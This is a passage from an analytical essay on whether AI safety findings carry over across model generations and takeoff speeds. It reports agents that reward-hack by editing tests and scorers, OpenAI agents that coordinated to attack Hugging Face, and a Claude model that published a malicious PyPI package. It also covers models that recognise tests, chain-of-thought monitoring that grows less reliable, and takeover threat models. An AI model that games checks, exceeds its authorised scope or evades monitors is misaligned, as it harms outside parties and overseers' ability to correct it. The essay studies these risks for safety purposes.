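The success rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7% is almost no oversight, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Even with a much higher success rate, the chance of keeping control would shrink if people had to repeat the process and any failure were final. Under Engels and colleagues' formula for the "half-life" of control, a 5% risk each time would reduce the chance of still being in control to one half after about 13 or 14 repetitions.

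These results count against assuming that a trusted model can oversee any successor, but they are weak evidence about the chance of success. The researchers measured single contests and calculated the chains from them, and they note that links between the steps could compound errors or reduce them. They also assumed that the trends would continue without levelling off. In the Backdoor Code contests they ran, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate presumably depends heavily on extending the trend. The more capable attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker attackers. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind those of late 2026, and they deceived only because the researchers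 prompted them to.

A more useful lesson is that how well oversight scales depends on the task. Developers should prefer forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra capability than the system it watches. Dividing the capability gap into several smaller steps helps most in these cases. When the system being watched would have the advantage even at equal capability, adding steps seems to make oversight less effective, and a single step is best.

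The size of the gap between generations is also disputed. Hubinger replied to Garriga-Alonso that smooth progress in AI is exponential, so the distance from one model to the next keeps growing and oversight gets harder each time. Another participant, who had worked on the ECI, answered that capabilities had risen linearly over time on both that index and Chatbot Arena, and that nothing in the current data showed a growing gap. Hubinger found it compelling that, in results from the research organisation METR, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling. He added that revenue from AI also grows exponentially and may reflect how much more work AI can do. Part of the disagreement is only about units, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. None of these figures measures whether an overseer's chance of catching its successor's misbehaviour stays the same, which is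 what matters to the iterative case.

### The limits its supporters concede

Leike says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because present models aren't really superhuman. People can read their output, write good training data and judge whether a change has helped. Once models act in ways that people don't understand, he says, improving their alignment would be like trying to raise a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved.

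Two other researchers who are hopeful about the approach see much the same limit to it. Hubinger told Garriga-Alonso that Anthropic still relies extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems. He hopes that AI systems can take over that work but says they are not close to doing so. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected. But he expects a lot to start breaking down once models are "qualitatively very superhuman".

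These concessions affect some premises more than others. Successive systems could go on differing by small steps after people can no longer see their failures. Anthropic could make training data against blackmail, for example, because people recognised blackmail. If a later agent did harm in a way that no reviewer understood, the developers wouldn't know what data to make. The iterative case is therefore most convincing up to the point where an AI can do AI research about as well as a human. Beyond that point, it depends on whether such an AI can work out what its makers could not, and whether they can tell if it has.

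A second worry is that alignment could keep improving, but too slowly to offset the greater harm that more capable agents can do. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not been enough to match the higher stakes. An agent that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor is still more dangerous if each failure can do ten times the damage.

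### Continuity as a reason for alarm

Paul Christiano has defended gradual takeoff for years, and Kulveit credits his 2018 writing with answering most of the usual objections to continuity. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto, speaking only for himself. He opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

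He has no quantitative model behind this and told the audience that any figure expresses a subjective opinion, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) also notes. He feels that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make takeover about as likely as not. He hopes for much better odds but thinks the risk will stay exceptionally high even if governments respond in realistic ways.

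Christiano holds this view while still believing in continuity. In *returning to arc*, a post from the summer of 2026, he says that his 2016 description of future AI fits the AI of 2026 well. He suspects that the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will, if anything, be smaller than those of the past ten years. This is close to claiming continuity of kind, and it makes present failures more worrying.

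Christiano argues that when developers train agents to get high scores, the agents learn to take unintended actions that raise the score. Developers then penalise the cheating they can see. An agent might respond by giving up cheating, or it might keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. Christiano thinks that evidence from the last few years has made the second response look more likely. An agent that tries to avoid penalties has a reason to stop people from detecting what it did. If it is capable enough, it also has a reason to stop them from regaining control, because they would use that control to retrain it. It could therefore attempt a takeover without acquiring any grand ambition.

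In the lectures he points to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he thinks followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. But *returning to arc* says that "nothing interesting or conceptually surprising" has to change between a model that hacks a company for reward and one that would try to overthrow a government. The same behaviour would only have to appear in smarter and smarter models.

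Leike and Christiano both expect the next systems to resemble present ones. Leike emphasises that the ability to find and fix failures will carry over, while Christiano emphasises the training that causes them. A warning about cheating still applies to later agents if developers keep rewarding agents for results and their fixes don't remove the tendency to cheat. Similarity between generations supports this warning directly, but reassurance also requires that the fixes keep working on more capable agents and that overseers can still tell whether they do.

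Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that present methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He told a reader that takeover is also a real danger if the methods still work, because developers might apply them badly. He expects failures to be strongly correlated. If capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up, every attempt to shape what they learn will fail for the same reason. Monitoring methods might likewise all fail once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out to them. In either case, the backups in the handover calculation would fail together.

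He is also sceptical about how much another round of learning would teach. He would no longer bet that seeing current methods fail will lead researchers to better ones, because the failures already look familiar. ARC is therefore working on a backup, trying to explain mathematically how a neural network produces its behaviour and use the explanation to predict what it will do in new situations. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) adds that he expects large parts of AI development will soon become extremely hard for people to follow. People would then have to rely on AI to review AI, even though it may be able to hide what it is doing.

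The argument is weakest where it moves from an agent that cheats to one that holds on to power. Christiano says it is unclear whether scaling up present training would make models robustly seek reward, although he thinks some of the alternatives are worse. In a later interview, he made the related claim that an incident like the Hugging Face attack could be very hard to recover from if it involved a far more capable model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), thinks this claim is probably a crux for many people. He finds the danger plausible but lists ways it could end better. The AI might collect its reward and stop trying to keep control, it might refuse to begin because of the consequences, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible.

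Researchers could test part of the disagreement on each new generation of agents. They would train an agent with a monitor that penalises cheating, then measure cheating with a second check that was not used in training and that the agent has no reason to expect. If both show about the same drop in cheating, the fix has probably changed the agent's general behaviour, which would support Leike. If only the first monitor shows a drop, the agent has learned to avoid being caught, as Christiano fears. The comparison would be informative only as long as the second check could still detect cheating by more capable agents.

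## How findings have fared across agent generations, 2025 to 2026

Companies released several generations of agents between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026, so researchers can already check how well findings about one generation hold for the next. Each release is a small test of transfer, and a fairly easy one because the same few developers trained the models in broadly the same way, though some gains in capability between releases were large.

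The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured one of the larger gains. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network intended as its hardest hacking test. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, taking a median of 15.4 hours compared with GPT-6 Astra's 42.6.

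The test was easier than a real break-in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Sol's score of zero did not indicate that its successor would succeed every time. A finding about what agents cannot do may stop being true with the next release. Findings about how agents behave could last longer, since a developer can make a model more capable without changing how it tends to behave.

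### Cheating for a score

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the newest models cheated on tasks in software development and AI research. METR had first tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make sure that the instructions were clear and that cheating was difficult. The models still changed the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of an existing answer that the scorer used to check their work. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they knew users would not want them. METR concluded that the models had understood the users' goals but were misaligned with them.

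In November 2025, Anthropic's paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* reported that a model that learned to reward hack in realistic training environments also became misaligned in other ways. Ten months later, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this again and found that misalignment rose clearly once a model began to hack, but not in training runs where the model never learned to hack. This is still a correlation, but it is better evidence of causation than the Qwen Team's, because it compares whole training runs instead of single attempts by one model.

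By the spring of 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judges it plausible that AI agents working at the four developers could have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person's knowledge, and that they had reasons to try. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models and datasets.

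Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. On 8 July OpenAI had started running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, using several models including GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not intended.

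OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, discovered other agents while looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 came to use a shared message board, mainly to find a general way to fool the scorer. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were trying primarily to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The attack was unnecessary, because the agents had worked out how to produce the strings they needed within hours of starting the board. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never added such a check.

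METR's 2025 account describes most of this behaviour well. Agents that could not earn a score honestly tried to get it by other means, despite recognising that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. But the account did not predict the scale or the organisation. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of the 30 runs that investigators sampled at random had received work traceable to it. Some agents also risked their own scores on experiments to learn something useful to the others. That is surprising if training rewards each agent only for its own success, although some of these agents already thought they had spoiled their chances.

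The incident does not provide a rate comparable with earlier ones. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, and impossible tasks gave many of them an unusually strong reason to cheat. The cause is also unresolved. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents in training, and The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Christiano's view that training for high scores produces such attacks fits the agents' apparent motive, but the investigation did not test it.

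### Recognising a test

In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. If ordinary training has this effect, later models, which developers train for longer, should recognise tests more often.

Later figures also suggest that evaluation awareness is rising. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of 29% for that model. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo saw signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. These figures come from different models, tests and counting methods, so they support an upward direction but not a growth rate. A model that writes more reasoning also has more chances to mention that it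 might be in a test.

The true rates could be higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures a related habit, which OpenAI calls metagaming, of reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI counts only the reasoning that the model writes down, so a model that took the same considerations into account without writing them down would appear not to have noticed the test.

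The consequences have become more serious as the figures have risen. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra, but concluded that these "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as Transformer reports. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card, saying that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures against the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

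A model can behave worse because it thinks nothing is real, whereas the obvious worry in 2025 was that it would behave better when it recognised a test. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, which wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

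Anthropic doubts that this belief explains much. When its researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. The rate of misconduct in a simulation could therefore be too low, because a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, or too high, because it uses the simulation to justify misconduct.

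### Reading what a model writes

Researchers in 2025 had some reason to hope that written reasoning would let them see such problems. METR (2025) found that when a model used a clue that required written reasoning, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. A mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called reading the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents, according to Gizmodo.

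OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning that such monitoring is fragile has therefore held up better than the hope placed in it. METR's result may still be true, since it concerned tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. But more capable models can presumably do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so METR's result would apply to a shrinking share of their work.

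The model's design may matter as well. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and lets the model do more of its calculation internally. Forkast says this makes Astra's reasoning less legible. The safety experts in Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily blame it for any difficulty with Astra. A looped Transformer is still a neural network that developers train in the usual stages, so this is a small break in continuity of kind. Yet it could threaten a monitoring method, which suggests that the method depends heavily on details that developers are free to change.

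Anthropic's experience shows a different weakness, one that can arise without a new architecture. In July 2026 it said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this on what the models had written, and later said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Anthropic also tested several monitors on the incidents. One type, which reads the chain of thought after the event to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, although Anthropic was testing them on failures it already knew about.

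### Attacks that nobody asked for

In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It then built a simulation to study such behaviour without risk to outsiders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results for three OpenAI models. AISI counted how often each model, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks.

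GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra still completed attacks occasionally after AISI changed the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems. GPT-5.5's results therefore did not predict the behavior of the next two models.

OpenAI's own tests point in the opposite direction. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised targets. It reports that Astra never did so, even without the released product's safeguards.

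| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation: runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident: cases in which the model went beyond its authorised targets | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks: flags for more serious misaligned behaviour | Baseline | About half as many |

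Both sets of results could be accurate. AISI's main figure counts completed attacks, so it would rise as agents became more skilled, even if they were no more inclined to attack, and Zero Energy shows how much more skilled Astra is. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even a highly skilled agent does not attack outsiders if it keeps to its instructions. Evaluation awareness could distort both tests, if Astra suspected a trap in OpenAI's and noticed signs of a simulation in AISI's. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results.

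OpenAI's developers also knew exactly which failure they wanted to prevent. Astra's perfect score on a test modelled on that failure is good evidence that they reduced it, but weaker evidence about an attack in a different setting. AISI similarly found information from earlier incidents valuable for testing a new model, but says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains an urgent and open problem.

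Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The percentages do not reflect this change. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

In Anthropic's tests, newer models misbehaved less often. The company recreated elements of the recent incidents, including an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that these figures may not hold in the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It considers recklessness and biased reasoning known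 kinds of failure because it had reported milder forms in earlier models, but its testing before release had not shown that the problem could be this severe.

### Whether fixes carry over

A behaviour that recurs in each generation of agents is less worrying if its remedy also works in each generation. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the most systematic recent evidence on remedies. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The agents invented training methods and tried them on small public models with two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip.

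For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They then combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, so agents could not win by mastering a single test. When the researchers let agents optimise against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

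For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains held. Because the larger models went through the corrective training themselves, the experiment does not show what happens when developers fix a model and then make it more capable. Chen and colleagues say they did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is what an agent's developers would usually do next.

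The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. The researchers' check for lost capability could not distinguish falls of that size from chance, so although it can rule out a collapse, it does not show that the models stayed equally useful.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some alignment-related training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had produced about 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

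Here a weaker model did improve a stronger one, as the hope for trusted handovers requires, but the difference between the two was small. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the ECI and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158, a gap equal to about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. People also chose the failures and supplied the ways to measure them. Chen and colleagues expect the hardest problems to be failures that nobody has a benchmark for and failures that appear only over days of work, since each attempt to fix the latter would take much longer. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the main study's 1,601 attempts at a method. None of these became a reported result, but they note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

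Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. OpenAI's defense against it has carried over between full-sized models, but only because OpenAI kept strengthening both the training and the tests. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and expanded this training for Astra. On its test of hidden instructions in outside material, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut successful attacks by a factor of about eighteen. OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

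Reward hacking has been harder to fix. Inoculation prompting tells a model during training that hacking is acceptable in that setting, in the hope that the habit will not spread into wider misconduct. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to hack under such prompts were about as well aligned as models that never learned to hack. The explanation for inoculation prompting seemed to imply that teaching a model beforehand that hacking is compatible with good conduct would give the same protection. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this by first training a model on synthetic documents that presented hacking that way. The model adopted the belief and defended it under adversarial questioning and in debate, but the belief did not prevent the wider misalignment.

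The successful version may be less secure than its scores suggest. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this sort of misalignment until something in the context triggers it. If so, a test without the trigger would not detect it.

Anthropic's record shows that a fix can last while a related failure goes unnoticed. In January 2026 Jan Leike reported that one measured kind of harmful behaviour by agents had stayed at essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later discovered that, in the same month, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort an exercise. Since then, Anthropic has found that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduces biased reasoning on a test not used in training. This may partly explain why its newest models do better, though they still often failed in a recreation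 of the incident.

### What lasted

Across these cases, findings about agents' tendencies and the direction of trends have held up better than exact rates or monitoring methods. Agents still cheat for scores when honest work fails, even when they can tell that cheating is wrong. They also recognise tests more often. The rates changed severalfold from one model to the next, and the chain of thought became less reliable for monitoring within about a year of the results that had encouraged its use.

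Some trends have been inconsistent. Unrequested attacks, for example, became more common in one test of Astra and disappeared in another, possibly because developers can train models directly to stay within their assigned scope, and the result depends on how well that training covers a given situation. Evaluation awareness may be more persistent because the skills that help a model understand its task also help it notice a test. If so, a trend that follows from capability deserves more trust than one that depends on what developers choose to correct.

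The evidence that findings hold across agent generations is weaker for causes than for behaviours. A second set of experiments again found a link between learning to hack and wider misalignment, which is good evidence for that link. But nobody has established why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic searched its training for the source of biased reasoning and found no single cause. It did find examples of such reasoning in its reinforcement-learning runs, but they did not become more common during training, which counts somewhat against the simple explanation that those runs rewarded it.

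The cases are also a biased sample. Researchers are more likely to write about a failure that returns than one that disappears, so the record may overstate how persistent failures are. Much of the evidence also concerns a single step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so there are fewer independent tests than results.

Every model in these tests was a large neural network that went through the usual pre-training and post-training, and even Astra's looped design is a variation on that approach. The tests do not show whether findings would survive a change in how AI is built. They also all took place below the critical threshold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could not stop people from reading their messages, investigating the attack and changing how OpenAI trains its models. The record can support forecasts about the next few generations of similar agents, but it contains no example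 of a finding that held for a system able to prevent its own correction.

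## How takeoff assumptions change what can be learned in time

Each new model of 2025 and 2026 let researchers check whether earlier findings still held. Takeoff will determine how many more of these checks they can make before AI becomes superhuman, and how much they will learn from each. The four main scenarios differ in which senses of continuity hold.

| Scenario | Continuity in inputs | Continuity in time | Continuity of kind | Continuity of stakes |
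|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and even | Holds | Holds | Likely from one model to the next, doubtful over decades | Possible, if developers widen agents' access gradually |
| Fast and even | Holds, if AI's own research counts as effort | Fails at the highest speeds | Likely from one model to the next, but hard to check | Hard to preserve, since the critical threshold may be weeks away |
| A jump within the current paradigm | Fails, or seems to | Fails | Mostly holds | May fail along with capability |
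| A change of paradigm | May hold or fail | May hold or fail | Fails | May hold if the new systems start out weak |

Here, "the current paradigm" means large neural networks that developers pre-train on human-made data and then improve with reinforcement learning. One scenario can turn into another. For example, a slow takeoff could speed up once AI systems do most of the research, and those systems could then discover a new paradigm.

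### Counting learning rounds

Some simple arithmetic shows how much speed matters. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that 45 ECI points separate present agents from the first superhuman ones, slightly more than the index rose between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody knows the real distance. If the gap is G points, capability rises by r points a year and a learning round takes T years, then the number of complete rounds is

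G / (r × T), rounded down

| Rate of progress | Time to gain 45 points | Complete six-month rounds | Complete one-month rounds | Points gained in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 3 years | 6 | 36 | 1.25 |
| 30 points a year | 18 months | 3 | 18 | 2.5 |
| 150 points a year | 3.6 months | 0 | 3 | 12.5 |

The size of the capability gain between rounds (last column) matters as much as the number of rounds. At the highest speed, a finding from one monthly round would have to hold for a system 12.5 points more capable, a gain that takes ten months at the lowest speed. People would learn less from three rounds with steps that large than from three rounds with small ones.

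Six months is a guess at the length of a round, and some rounds have been quicker. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by early September OpenAI had tested its next model on an evaluation based on the attack. But that failure was easy to notice, and nobody has yet established its cause. When an early Claude model broke into outside systems in January, Anthropic did not find out until months later, so detecting a failure can itself take up much of a round.

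Developers do not wait for a study of one model to finish before they train the next. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. At that pace, several successors would exist before a six-month study of one model ended. Outside researchers would be even further behind because they can only study released models.

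### How fast progress is now

The best public evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

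Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

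Multiplying the illustration's 15 points a year by 1.1 leaves time for five complete six-month learning rounds, while multiplying it by 2.9 leaves time for two. Both results assume that the new rate stays constant.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. People still direct the work, mostly using AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR's Thomas Kwa had reached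 a similar conclusion in July by a different method. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make the report harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before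 October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The finding that Anthropic has accelerated therefore deserves more confidence than the factor-of-two estimate.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety research, a check that matters especially for learning rounds. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The public therefore has evidence that capabilities research has sped up but no comparable evidence that safety research has kept pace.

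METR also found weaknesses in how Anthropic judges its own progress. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines the August edition, agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that notices acceleration late has less time to prepare for it.

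### Whether progress will keep accelerating

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, the obvious worry is that more capable AI will raise it again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen without any further growth in staff or computing power. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when one of its inputs rises by 1%. With A for the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ for the rate at which people and AI improve them, and C for AI capability, acceleration sustains itself if

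ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

ε(Ȧ, A) measures whether past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find. The product describes the route through AI itself, in which better algorithms make models more capable, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. If the total is below 1, growth gradually slows unless people add more staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain since coding agents launched is 9% per point, though they see ample evidence that it has been rising. Because gains compound, ten points would multiply productivity by about 2.4 at 9% per point and by about 4 at 15%.

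This estimate is consistent with METR's, because AI could have doubled Anthropic's pace even if the feedback is still too weak to keep increasing that pace. The feedback could also weaken after passing the threshold, if research ran short of human judgement, data or chips for experiments. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but is not confident in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

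METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built such a model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is runaway progress in AI software without a matching increase in chips. In the model, its size depends on how much full automation initially speeds up research, how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and how far software is from its ultimate limits. They guess there is about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress covers the whole 45-point gap in the illustration, so even in the likelier outcome there would be time for only one complete six-month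 round. These probabilities apply only after AI has fully automated AI research, which METR says has not yet happened at Anthropic.

Forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive differ widely. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government will exist within a year if developers do not slow down. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

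The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Christiano gave a probability for an early date, and his median could be some years later. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, in which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered before METR's report came out. Christiano names that report and AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research as his main recent reasons for changing his mind. These differences don't explain the whole gap between the forecasts, since superintelligence is an even higher bar than AGI. Christiano also relies partly on non-public evidence, so his forecast and METR's report should not count as two independent warnings.

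In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) showed a smaller gap between two other forecasters. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Even Erdil's 20% makes a fast takeoff likely enough to plan for.

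### Findings in a slow and even takeoff

At 15 points a year, all four kinds of finding have a reasonable chance of transferring. Researchers can measure a behaviour again in each generation, so they don't need the old rate to stay accurate. They have time to train models under different rewards and learn what causes the behaviour. Developers can replace a fix when it stops working. Companies can find out which containment measures and approvals fail while the damage is still limited.

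Slow progress does not remove the critical threshold, however, and it gives AI systems more time to change. If AGI arrives in 2050, researchers could complete about 48 six-month rounds first, but the last systems they study might have little in common with the first. Going back the same number of years from 2026 leads to 2002, a decade before AlexNet transformed image recognition. Few measurements of an AI system from that year would help anyone understand a coding agent. Longer timelines give people more chances to learn but make findings from 2026 less likely to stay relevant, so someone who shares the panel's forecast has reason to be optimistic about learning in general but sceptical about how much researchers can learn from today's agents.

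### Findings in a fast and even takeoff

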